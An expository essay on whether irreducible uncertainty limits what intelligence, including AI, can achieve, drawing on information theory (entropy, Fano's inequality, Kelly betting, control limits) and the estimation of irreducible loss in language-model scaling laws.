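# Does unpredictability in the world set a ceiling on useful intelligence?

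## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Some outcomes stay uncertain however well anyone reasons about them, because the information that would settle them is missing or can't be measured. The main question is whether this unpredictability puts an upper limit on what intelligence can achieve. For artificial intelligence (AI), a further question is whether any such limit is close enough to human ability to slow the development of systems far more capable than people.

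The best-known picture of a mind without this limit dates from 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and was vast enough to do the calculation. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers called it Laplace's demon. As *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) points out, Laplace was arguing that people need probability to deal with their ignorance, not arguing for the demon itself. Within two pages of describing it, he attributes our uncertainty about the path of an air molecule to ignorance.

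Only some of the demon's powers are matters of intelligence. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) lists unlimited calculation, perfect knowledge of the laws by which a system changes, and perfect observation of its present state. It then introduces two apprentices who can also calculate without limit. The senior apprentice knows the true laws but has slightly imprecise measurements, and so can offer only probabilities. The freshman has imprecise measurements and a slightly wrong model as well. In the paper's example, the two forecast the number of fish in a pond, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the freshman's model is never wrong by more than 0.005 over a single week. After four weeks the two forecasts still overlap fairly well. After eight they have almost nothing in common, and the freshman is confidently wrong despite having unlimited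 computing power. The pond is a simplified model whose equations magnify small errors, so the example shows what can happen rather than what usually does.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) made a related argument about AI, that unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill. Writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, they take a superintelligence to be something with as much cognitive ability, computing power and memory as one likes, still subject to the laws of physics. They grant that there are reasons to expect it to outdo people in almost every area, since it would be suspicious if humans were near the maximum, and AI already beats people at some tasks.

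How much room there is above human performance depends on the task. A ceiling is a level of performance on a stated task that no agent with the same observations and actions can exceed. Headroom is the distance between present performance, human or AI, and that ceiling. Heninger and Johnson give two ways headroom can be small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Two careful players of tic-tac-toe always draw, and a genius could do no better. Or the task may be so hard that the ceiling itself is low. A child who calls a fair coin before each toss will be right half the time in the long run, and a superintelligence could do no better.

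### Entropy, and a coin

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome. For an outcome Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) A fair coin carries 1 bit, a coin with two heads carries none, and a European roulette wheel with 37 equally likely pockets carries about 5.2.

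Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains after making full use of the information X. It is the average of the entropy of Y given each possible value of X, weighted by the probability of that value. It is never larger than H(Y), so on average, information does not make a good reasoner more uncertain.

The coin shows how much the remaining uncertainty depends on X. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, so an observer who doesn't see the starting side faces one full bit of uncertainty. But the coins landed on the side they started from 50.8% of the time, so an observer who sees that side before the toss has about 0.9998 bit left. The tossers also differed. One person's coin landed on its starting side in 60% of 2,800 tosses, and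 an observer who knows this and sees the starting side has about 0.97 bit left. These gains are tiny, and thinking harder about the same facts won't increase them.

Better measurement can reduce uncertainty about a coin toss. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and according to TPR's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. Someone who knows the machine's settings and has seen one toss has essentially no uncertainty about the next. A machine that films a human toss would reduce the uncertainty without eliminating it. If it called nine tosses in ten correctly, 0.47 bit of uncertainty would remain.

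It would need a good camera, though. Chandra (2020), in *Can One Hear the Fate of a Coin?*, notes that ordinary video takes at most 60 pictures a second, which is too few to follow the spin. Chandra used a phone's microphone instead, because a struck coin rings, and the ringing gets louder and softer as the coin turns. About 200 tossed quarters spun some 55 times a second. Chandra did not try to predict the result, which is harder. Such a coin turns about 27 times in half a second, so an error of 2% in the spin rate is enough to swap heads for tails.

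Environmental entropy is the uncertainty that remains after an agent has made the best use of everything it can observe. It depends on both the agent and the world, so two equally intelligent agents with different instruments face different amounts of it.

### Which uncertainty could a better mind remove?

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains given the available information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from an agent's failure to use or learn what is available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the coin, with 1 bit of uncertainty in each case, but can look up the word in a dictionary and learn that it means head.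 Intelligence and study can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so a ceiling has to come from aleatoric uncertainty.

A probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that somebody who knows a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance, and so does somebody who has no idea how the coin is weighted. A forecast of 50% may therefore come from a perfect forecaster facing an event with truly even odds, or from a poor one who has missed something.

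The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also moves. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two groups that overlap on one measurement, so no rule based on it can sort every member correctly. Adding a second measurement separates the groups, so the apparent noise came from leaving it out. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data, further measurements or a richer model.

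Whether an agent can reduce its uncertainty can depend on which resource it gets more of, as Young (2026) proves with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All of the agent's data come from one place, where the observations are coin flips unrelated to the bit, but it has to predict an observation in a second place, where the observation equals the bit. No amount of data from the first place reduces the agent's 1 bit of uncertainty, while one observation from the second removes all of it. Young therefore separates the epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from the part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The construction is artificial, but the problem is common. A system that has read the whole medical literature may learn nothing about a new drug by reading it again, and a good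 deal from one trial.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) says that some uncertainty could not be removed by any instrument or experiment, but that less uncertainty is of this kind than the word "irreducible" suggests. The roll of a die is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details. But in standard quantum mechanics, the moment when a radioactive atom decays is random by physical law, and no richer model makes it predictable. Most uncertainty in ordinary life at first seems to be like the die's, due to details the model leaves out. Some of it may come from quantum events whose effects have grown to visible size, and how much does is an empirical question.

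So anyone who argues for a ceiling has to say what they are holding fixed. Low ceilings are easy to find if we hold today's instruments fixed. But intelligent agents also build instruments and design experiments, and an agent that does this well can raise a ceiling that it could never have passed by reasoning alone.

### Three limits that need three arguments

Arguments that unpredictability will restrain AI tend to conflate limits on prediction, limits on what an agent can achieve, and limits on how fast AI can improve. Heninger and Johnson move quickly from a limit on prediction to a limit on usefulness. They show that chaotic systems, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially, cannot be predicted for long. They conclude that such a system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence", because an agent that cannot predict better cannot plan better either. But they add that many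 tasks undoubtedly still have ample room for improvement.

A forum post, *Why entropy means you might not have to worry as much*, makes a much bolder argument. It claims that errors accumulate in any AI's predictions until the predictions resemble noise, that a weaker rival can then win by luck, and that no single AI can therefore stay dominant. The second and third claims don't follow from the ones before them. Both sides' forecasts may fail eventually while one side's fail much later, and a rival that could win by luck may do so only one time in a thousand.

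Roulette shows that achieving a goal can require little foresight. A casino cannot predict a single spin, yet on a European wheel it expects to keep 2.7% of whatever players stake at random, because it sets the payouts. Players can also gain from a little foresight. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (Small and Tse, 2012) showed that knowing the initial position, velocity and acceleration of the ball and wheel turns the 2.7% expected loss into an expected gain of at least 18%. At the usual payout of 35 to 1, an 18% gain needs only about a 3.3% chance of winning on each number backed, against 2.7% for a random guess. Accurate prediction can also give no control over the outcome, as when astronomers predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them.

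To show that unpredictability limits achievement, one therefore has to show that success at the task depends on outcomes nobody can foresee and that there is no way around them. Readers who replied to Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong thought the essay lacked this argument. One observed that people forecast the weather as far ahead as they can, and otherwise find ways of handling whatever weather comes. Another complained that "not omniscient" and "little headroom" are separate claims, and gave the example of an AI that could do what 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do, each working at 100 times human speed. It would not be omniscient, but it would have an enormous advantage over the present human race. That seems right about headroom overall, but particular tasks would still have low ceilings, such as guessing a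 coin toss, which 10 trillion people can do no better than one.

How fast AI improves is a separate question from how high the ceiling is. An AI might reach a low ceiling in a week or take a century to approach a high one. A ceiling on a task such as forecasting next month's weather slows the improvement of AI only if AI research depends on that task or runs into similar noise.

### Ceilings, diminishing returns and costs

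Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of intelligence or research effort yields less than the one before, which can happen without any ceiling. Heninger and Johnson mention that better measurement of a chaotic system brings only logarithmic returns. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about 3.3 days. The next tenfold improvement, probably much harder to achieve, adds only another 3.3 days. The returns to precision keep shrinking, but this arithmetic sets no limit on how far the forecast can reach. A ceiling requires an extra premise, such as Heninger and Johnson's claim that no instrument can reduce uncertainty below the atomic scale.

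There can also be a ceiling without diminishing returns. A student might gain one mark for every hour of study until they reach full marks, so their earlier results would not show that the ceiling was near. Slowing gains don't prove that there is a ceiling either, since a quantity can keep rising without limit even as its growth slows.

Limits on energy and computation are different from both. Chess has no hidden information and no dice, so the environmental entropy of the best move is zero. Players fall short of perfect play because the calculation is too large. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* therefore treats time, energy and information as three separate resources, though it offers no settled theory of how they trade off. The distinction matters in practice because cheaper computers and better algorithms ease limits on energy and computation but don't help someone who has to call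 a coin before it is tossed.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how fast the world changes as a result. It is separate from when AI reaches human ability and from whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff as one that lasts months or years and a fast one as one that lasts days or even hours. The chapter treats the difference as important because a slow takeoff leaves time to find the faults in one system and correct them in the next.

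If the ceilings on the tasks that matter were just above human performance, AI could not go far beyond people on those tasks. If AI research itself had such a ceiling, making AI researchers more intelligent would add little to the speedup in AI development that already came from having more of them and from their working faster.

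## How uncertainty limits decisions and control

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another. For a state of the world X and an observation Y, it is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

the uncertainty about X before the observation minus the uncertainty after it. Suppose a tipster calls a fair coin toss correctly 70% of the time. There is 1 bit of uncertainty before the tip and 0.881 bits after it, so the tip carries 0.119 bits. A tipster who is right 60% of the time provides only 0.029 bits. Several theorems use this quantity to limit how well an agent can guess, bet or control a system.

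### Thinking adds no observations

Suppose a fact about the world, V, influences an agent's observations Y, and the agent draws a conclusion V̂ from them. The data processing inequality is

I(V;V̂) ≤ I(V;Y).

An agent's conclusion about a fact cannot carry more information about that fact than the agent's observations do. This assumes only that the fact affects the conclusion through the observations alone, so "observations" must include everything the agent has ever taken in, including whatever its designers built into it. If everything a doctor knows carries 0.3 bits of information about whether a patient has a certain disease, more thought cannot raise that to 0.4.

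The inequality also holds for agents that choose their own experiments, as Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. The right-hand side then covers both the chosen experiments and their results. Choosing better experiments can increase that side, but the agent still has to run them to get the information.

An observer with limited computing power, such as a chess player, can reduce its uncertainty about the best move by computing, even though the rules already determine that move. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from the rules alone, without any human games to learn from. In the usual information-theoretic sense it learned almost nothing, which is plainly the wrong description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace this error to the assumption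 that the observer can compute without limit.

Finzi and colleagues define a kind of entropy for observers with limited computing time. Among programs that run within a fixed time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program's length and the bits still needed to specify the data with its help. The bits still needed are the time-bounded entropy. The program's length, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can learn. Time-bounded entropy can be much larger than ordinary entropy. For example, a pseudorandom number generator might stretch a secret seed of 256 bits into a million bits that look random. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy for any feasible time limit is nearly a million bits, provided that secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe.

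The data processing inequality therefore limits an ideal reasoner, and people and AI systems are below that limit. Better reasoning helps them until they have extracted all the information in their observations. The inequality does not measure how far below the limit they are.

### From remaining uncertainty to errors

Fano's inequality converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If V has M possible values and an agent's guess V̂ is wrong with probability P, then

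H(V|V̂) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(M − 1),

where H₂(P) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability P. Scarlett and Cevher give the intuition. To clear up what is still uncertain after the guess, first ask whether the guess was right, which accounts for H₂(P) bits. If it was wrong, finding the true value among the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits more. When a lot of uncertainty remains, only a high error rate can account for it. By the data processing inequality, H(V|V̂) is at least H(V|Y), so the limit applies to every method of guessing from the same observations.

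With two possible outcomes, the last term disappears. An observer with 0.47 bit of uncertainty left about a coin toss must be wrong at least 10% of the time, and can be wrong more often. Suppose a camera fails on 47% of tosses and reveals the result on the rest. The average remaining uncertainty is again 0.47 bit, but the observer has to guess blindly whenever the camera fails, and so is wrong 23.5% of the time.

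The limit can be looser still when there are many possibilities. Scarlett and Cevher show that with M equally likely hypotheses and n yes/no observations, the error rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)/log₂ M. For a million suspects and nine answers, this gives a minimum error rate of about 50%. But nine answers can only narrow a million suspects down to about 2,000, so the detective will actually be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. For a 90% chance of success, the formula gives a minimum of 17 answers, but the detective actually needs 20. A task's ceiling can therefore be much lower than Fano's inequality indicates. The same inequality also limits how reliably any language model can guess the next word of a text.

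### How fast a bettor's wealth can grow

An error rate doesn't measure the value of a better guess. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) found a setting in which the value of a signal is exactly its mutual information. A gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while other people are still accepting bets at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler stakes everything and doubles the money each time. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler is certain to go broke eventually.

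Kelly therefore supposed that the gambler stakes a constant fraction f of the money each time. In the long run, the number of doublings per bet is

G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

This is highest when f = q − p, and its value is then

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q,

which is the mutual information between the wire's message and the result. With 60% accuracy, the best stake is 20% of the gambler's money, and wealth grows by about 0.029 bits per bet, doubling roughly every 34 bets. With 70% accuracy, the best stake is 40%, the growth rate is about 0.119 bits, and wealth doubles every 8 or 9 bets. After 100 bets, the 60% gambler will typically have about 7.5 times the original money and the 70% gambler about 3,700 times.

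If the signal allows at most 70% accuracy, that sets a hard ceiling on how fast these bets can grow the gambler's money, however intelligent the gambler is. Below the ceiling, each added point of accuracy raises the growth rate by more than the last, because for small advantages growth rises with the square of the edge over a coin toss. A gambler with 51% accuracy needs about 3,500 bets to double the money, while going from 60% to 70% quadruples the growth rate.

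The acceleration depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximise the expected gain on each bet, which is 20 cents with 60% accuracy and 40 cents with 70%. The improvement in accuracy doubles his expected income, whereas it quadruples the growth rate for a gambler who reinvests. The theorem also assumes that the gambler can vary the stakes and that the results of different games are independent.

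When the odds don't match the true chances and the bookmaker takes no cut, mutual information limits only the extra growth that the wire provides. A gambler who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and can bet at even odds, can grow their money at a rate of 0.119 bits per bet without the wire. Knowing more than the other bettors about how the world works is therefore another source of growth.

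*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) extends Kelly's result to any agent whose successes bring it more resources, such as budget, trust or computing power. The proof limits the extra growth an agent can get from a signal, compared with acting on prior knowledge alone. It considers only agents that divide their resources among options with fixed payoffs, so it doesn't cover actions that change the payoffs, such as inventing a vaccine. The paper's conclusion that "an agent cannot create value faster than it can perceive the world" is therefore broader than the theorem supports.

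### Uncertainty that changes no decision

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it makes an observation before deciding. It can be zero even when the observation removes a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a driver can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a back road, which is equally likely to take 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 or 70 minutes. A report of the back road's travel time provides 3 bits of information but has no value, because the main road is always faster. If the back road is instead equally likely to take 20 or 60 minutes, the report provides only 1 bit but saves the driver 10 minutes half the time, or 5 minutes on average.

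There is a limit in one direction only. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that the value of a single observation is at most

L √(I/2),

where L is the largest possible loss and I is the mutual information in nats between the observation and whatever the loss depends on. Little information means little value, but a lot of information need not mean a lot of value. For a simple bet, the limit is almost exact. If a wrong call on a fair coin costs $100, a guesser with no information loses $50 on average and one with a 60% tip loses $40. The tip is therefore worth $10, and the formula gives a maximum of $10.03.

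Because of the square root, a hundredth as much information may still be worth a tenth as much. The theorem also assumes that the agent decides immediately after the observation. Half the combination to a safe may be worthless to someone who must decide immediately, but worth a great deal to someone who expects to learn the other half.

The total entropy of an environment is a poor guide to how much its unpredictability limits an agent, because some of that entropy can be irrelevant to the agent's decisions. For example, nobody can predict the position of every leaf on a tree next week, but a gardener can tend the tree just as well without that information.

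### What a controller has to know

A gambler in Kelly's problem cannot influence the games. For agents that can act on a system, Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured how much control reduces the system's entropy. Let X be the system's state before the action, X′ its state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which determines the action. The entropy reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and the theorem is

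ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X;C).

The "best blind" term is the largest entropy reduction any controller could achieve without observing the system, across all possible probabilities of the starting states. I(X;C) is the information the controller has about the actual starting state. Each bit of this information can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the best blind reduction. The theorem covers one round of observing and acting, with fixed probabilities for how each state and action lead to the next state.

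The proof groups the occasions on which the controller acts by the action it chose. Within each group the action is always the same, as it would be for a blind controller, so the reduction in entropy cannot exceed the blind maximum. But the starting states within a group are, on average, already less uncertain than X was overall, by I(X;C). Adding I(X;C) to the blind maximum gives the limit. The starting probabilities differ from group to group, so the blind maximum has to cover every possible starting distribution.

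A lamp shows what each term means. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and its only button toggles it. Touchette and Lloyd analyse the equivalent case of a single binary digit that a controller can either flip or leave alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because toggling a lamp in an unknown state leaves its state unknown. Looking provides 1 bit of information, which lets the controller make sure the lamp is off. If the lamp also has an "off" button, the controller can press it without looking and remove the whole bit of uncertainty.

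This is why a strong actuator can do a lot with little information. The "off" button sends several starting states to one end state. In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd contrast these actions with toggles, which only rearrange the states, and with noisy actions, which can spread one state over several. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an online explanation of the theorem, gives the example of earplugs, which block sound without measuring it. Noise-cancelling headphones have to measure the incoming sound to cancel it, and can then let voices through. When a blind controller uses a strong action to remove entropy from the system, that entropy has to reappear in the controller or its surroundings.

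Having information isn't enough to achieve control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, and a player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player's aim is to make the output as predictable as possible. A player who sees the secret string can match it every time, so the output is always 00000. But if the player uses the same information to enter the opposite string every time, the two never match, and the output is no more predictable than the computer's pick.

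The game also has increasing returns to information. When the player sees none of the secret digits and plays as well as possible, the output has 4.94 bits of entropy. Seeing one digit reduces this to 4.85 bits, seeing four reduces it to 2.83, and seeing all five reduces it to zero. The last digit before the player reaches the ceiling therefore removes more uncertainty than the first four together. This can happen whenever success requires getting every part of something right.

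### From order to goals

A controller can keep entropy low and still fail. A heating system that keeps a house at exactly 50°C controls the temperature tightly but makes the house too hot to live in. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, though they treat the ability to limit it as a precondition. A 2026 extension of their theorem instead measures how far an agent's results are from a goal, which can be any set of probabilities over outcomes.

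The measure of distance from the goal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. The extension compares an agent with the best agent that lacks its information. The informed agent can get closer to the goal than the other agent by at most the mutual information between its actions and the information the other agent lacks, plus a correction term. The correction is zero when the informed agent hits the goal exactly.

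Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent wants to go out with an umbrella when it is raining and without one when it is dry. Staying at home counts as failure. An agent that can't observe the weather can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which leaves its results 1 bit away from the goal. An agent that goes out suitably equipped 99% of the time is only about 0.01 bits away. It must be getting information about the weather from somewhere, as the extension confirms.

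The original theorem gives no useful limit here. A blind agent that always stays at home always fails, so its result is perfectly predictable. It therefore reduces entropy by a full bit, the most a blind agent can achieve. The successful agent's results still have 0.08 bits of entropy, so it reduces entropy by only 0.92 bits. The theorem requires 0.92 to be no more than 1 plus the agent's information, which is true even if the agent has no information. Fano's inequality gives a much better limit. An onlooker could infer the weather from the agent's choices with an error rate of at most 1%, so those choices must carry at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather.

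Replacing entropy with expected utility in the original theorem doesn't work either, because the blind maximum covers every starting state, including convenient ones. For a combination lock, it would include the case where the lock happens to be set to the code the blind agent enters. In that case the blind agent opens the lock every time, so comparing it with an informed agent doesn't measure the value of knowing the code.

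An agent also needs information about how its environment works. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers environments with n states and m actions, and assumes that every possible way actions could lead from state to state is equally likely beforehand. It proves that an optimal policy, which gives the best action for every state, carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, or 2,000 bits for 1,000 states and 4 actions. By the data processing inequality, an agent that starts out ignorant and reliably finds the optimal policy must have gathered at least that much information. Real environments have regularities that an agent may know in advance, so it may need to learn less.

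### Attempts to define the most intelligent agent

The theorems so far concern particular tasks. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general measure of intelligence: the average reward an agent would earn across every environment a computer program could generate, with more weight given to environments with shorter programs. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI was meant to be the best possible by this standard. It considers every program that fits its observations, favours the shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because it would need unlimited computation.

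The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. This hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing the reference computer adds at most a fixed number of errors. It matters a great deal for an agent that acts. An agent that starts out believing that leaving a room is fatal will never leave, so it will never find out that it was wrong. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the measure of intelligence uses the same reference computer as AIXI. They wrote that this undermined every existing claim that AIXI was optimal.

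Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, treats this as a symptom of a wider mistake, imagining a software mind apart from the hardware and surroundings that give its outputs their effects. Bennett defines intelligence as learning to generalise from as few examples as possible. The best learner chooses the "weakest" rule that gets the examples right, meaning the one that excludes the fewest other possibilities. A physical system's vocabulary is the set of distinctions it can represent. Intelligence is at its maximum when a system uses the weakest correct rule and has the vocabulary that best allows such rules.

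Bennett describes this maximum as unattainable in practice, because any system people can build has a finite vocabulary, and a very large vocabulary could make tasks too hard to compute. More intelligence is also not always useful. Bennett thinks it is unlikely to improve a person's driving and says it gives no advantage in finding meaning in random noise. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

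The proof doesn't establish that conclusion, because it assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which may not resemble the tasks people care about. Finite systems also aren't necessarily weak just because none can reach the maximum. AIXI leaves out the cost of computation and the fact that an agent is part of the world it acts on. Bennett's framework includes the physical system but provides no scale on which to place humans. Neither approach shows whether the maximum is slightly or enormously above human ability.

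### When the sensors or the actions change

The ceilings in the theorems about guessing, betting and control apply to tasks with fixed sensors and fixed actions. A new sensor can raise the ceiling on one task but not on another. Suppose that a gambler whose tipster is right 70% of the time hires a second, equally good, who makes mistakes independently. If the gambler has to predict every result, accuracy stays at 70%, because the gambler follows the tipsters when they agree and has only a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. But if the gambler can vary the stakes, the second tipster helps. The two agree 58% of the time, and are then right about 84% of the time, so the gambler can bet heavily on those games and skip the rest. This raises the maximum growth rate from 0.119 to 0.219 bits per game.

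New actions can raise a ceiling without new information. In the game with the secret string, a player who sees nothing can reduce the entropy of the output only from 5 bits to 4.94. If the player also had a button that reset the output to 00000, they could reduce the entropy to zero.

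## The irreducible loss term in scaling laws and how it is estimated

The theorems about guessing, betting and control assume that the probabilities are known. Nobody knows the true probabilities of written text, so researchers estimate how uncertain the best possible reader would be about the next word. The most cited estimates come from training language models of many sizes, fitting a curve to the results and reading off the level at which the curve would flatten.

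A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, −log q is 0.69 nats when q is 50% and 4.6 nats when q is 1%.

Bigger models trained on more text have lower losses, and the fall is regular enough to describe with an equation, known as a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, along with a language model called Chinchilla:

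L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The term A/N^α is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss from its limited training text. Together they make up the reducible loss, which shrinks towards zero as N and D grow, leaving only the constant E, the irreducible loss.

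Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the equation in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the training text cuts the data term by about 22%. Each doubling therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before, and would do so even if E were zero.

### Why a perfect model would still have a loss

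Let X be the text so far and Y the next token. Let p be the true probability of a token, meaning how often it would follow X in an unlimited supply of text of the same kind, and let q be the model's probability. For any token,

−log q = −log p + log(p/q).

Now average both sides over all texts and the tokens that follow them. The average of −log p is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). The average of log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. So

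L = H(Y|X) + KL(p‖q).

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Therefore, no model that sees only X can have an average loss below H(Y|X), which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies as the loss of an ideal predictor.

Suppose that after a certain sentence the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives exactly those odds has an average loss of 0.881 bits, which is the entropy of the next word. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 1 bit, and an overconfident one that gives "tea" 90% has a loss of 1.10 bits. Better training could remove the extra 0.12 or 0.22 bits but not the 0.881.

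This equation is exact, but it doesn't contain N, D or E. E would equal the entropy of text only if models approached the true probabilities as they grew and the fitted curve stayed accurate far beyond the models used to fit it. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, and this interpretation is still common. For example, when Chen, Ni and colleagues project in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) how much computing power one design of image-and-text model needs to catch up with another, they assume that the data alone determine E.

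### How researchers find E

Nobody can measure E directly, because that would take an infinitely large model and an infinite amount of text. Researchers instead train many models, record their losses, and find the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit those losses. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated E at 1.69 nats per token.

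Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. They estimated E at 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the discrepancy arose because they had averaged the errors of the fit instead of summing them, which made their software stop searching before it reached the best values. The graph's colour scale ran from 2 to 5 nats, so both estimates of E are lower than any loss shown on it.

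The two fits are nearly indistinguishable for some mid-range models. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the original equation gives a loss of 2.531 nats and the refitted one gives 2.530. The fits can agree this closely even though their floors differ by 0.12 nats, because a curve that approaches a lower floor slowly can look much like one that approaches a higher floor quickly. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, the equations give total losses within 3% of each other, but the original gives a reducible loss of 0.23 nats and the refit only 0.16.

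This is a general problem with extrapolating such curves. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of published training runs and searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's. Extrapolated to 300 times the most compute used in the runs, these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in how much compute a model would need to reach a given loss. Some of this difference arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. E is the curve's value at infinity, so estimating it requires extrapolating much further.

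A model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal the irreducible loss, even if the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, tokens to which it gives a 70% chance come next 70% of the time. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out that a model which ignored the context and gave each token its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated. Its stated uncertainty would match its loss exactly, but that loss would be well above the irreducible loss because the model ignored the context.

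### Nats, bits and bytes

People often misread losses in nats as losses in bits. Chinchilla's 1.69 nats per token equals 2.44 bits per token, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.69 bits would correspond to a choice among only 3.2.

Losses per token are also hard to compare across models, because models split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens predicts fewer of them, but each is more uncertain. Losses per byte avoid this problem. In plain English text, one byte holds one character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that tokens averaged four to five characters in the models and texts they studied. If Chinchilla's tokens averaged four characters, its original floor would be about 0.61 bits per byte, or about 0.49 if they averaged five. Someone who mistook the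 nats for bits would get 0.42 instead of 0.61, which would make text seem much more predictable than the estimate implies.

### From a guessing game to 77 language models

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game. A person read part of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right. An identical twin who always guessed in the same order could reconstruct the passage from just the number of guesses each letter took. So the list of numbers contains all the information in the passage, and its entropy is easier to estimate because most of the numbers are 1. With 100 letters of context, Shannon put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Other researchers later got tighter limits by asking people to bet on the next letter as well as guess it.

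Language models are tested on a version of the same game, except that they give a probability to every possible answer at once. Because a model's average loss can't be below the entropy, each measured loss is an upper limit on the entropy, with no curve fitting needed. This holds only if the model has not seen the test passages, since a model that has memorised a page can predict it far better than any new reader. Estimating how far the entropy lies below the measured losses still requires extrapolation.

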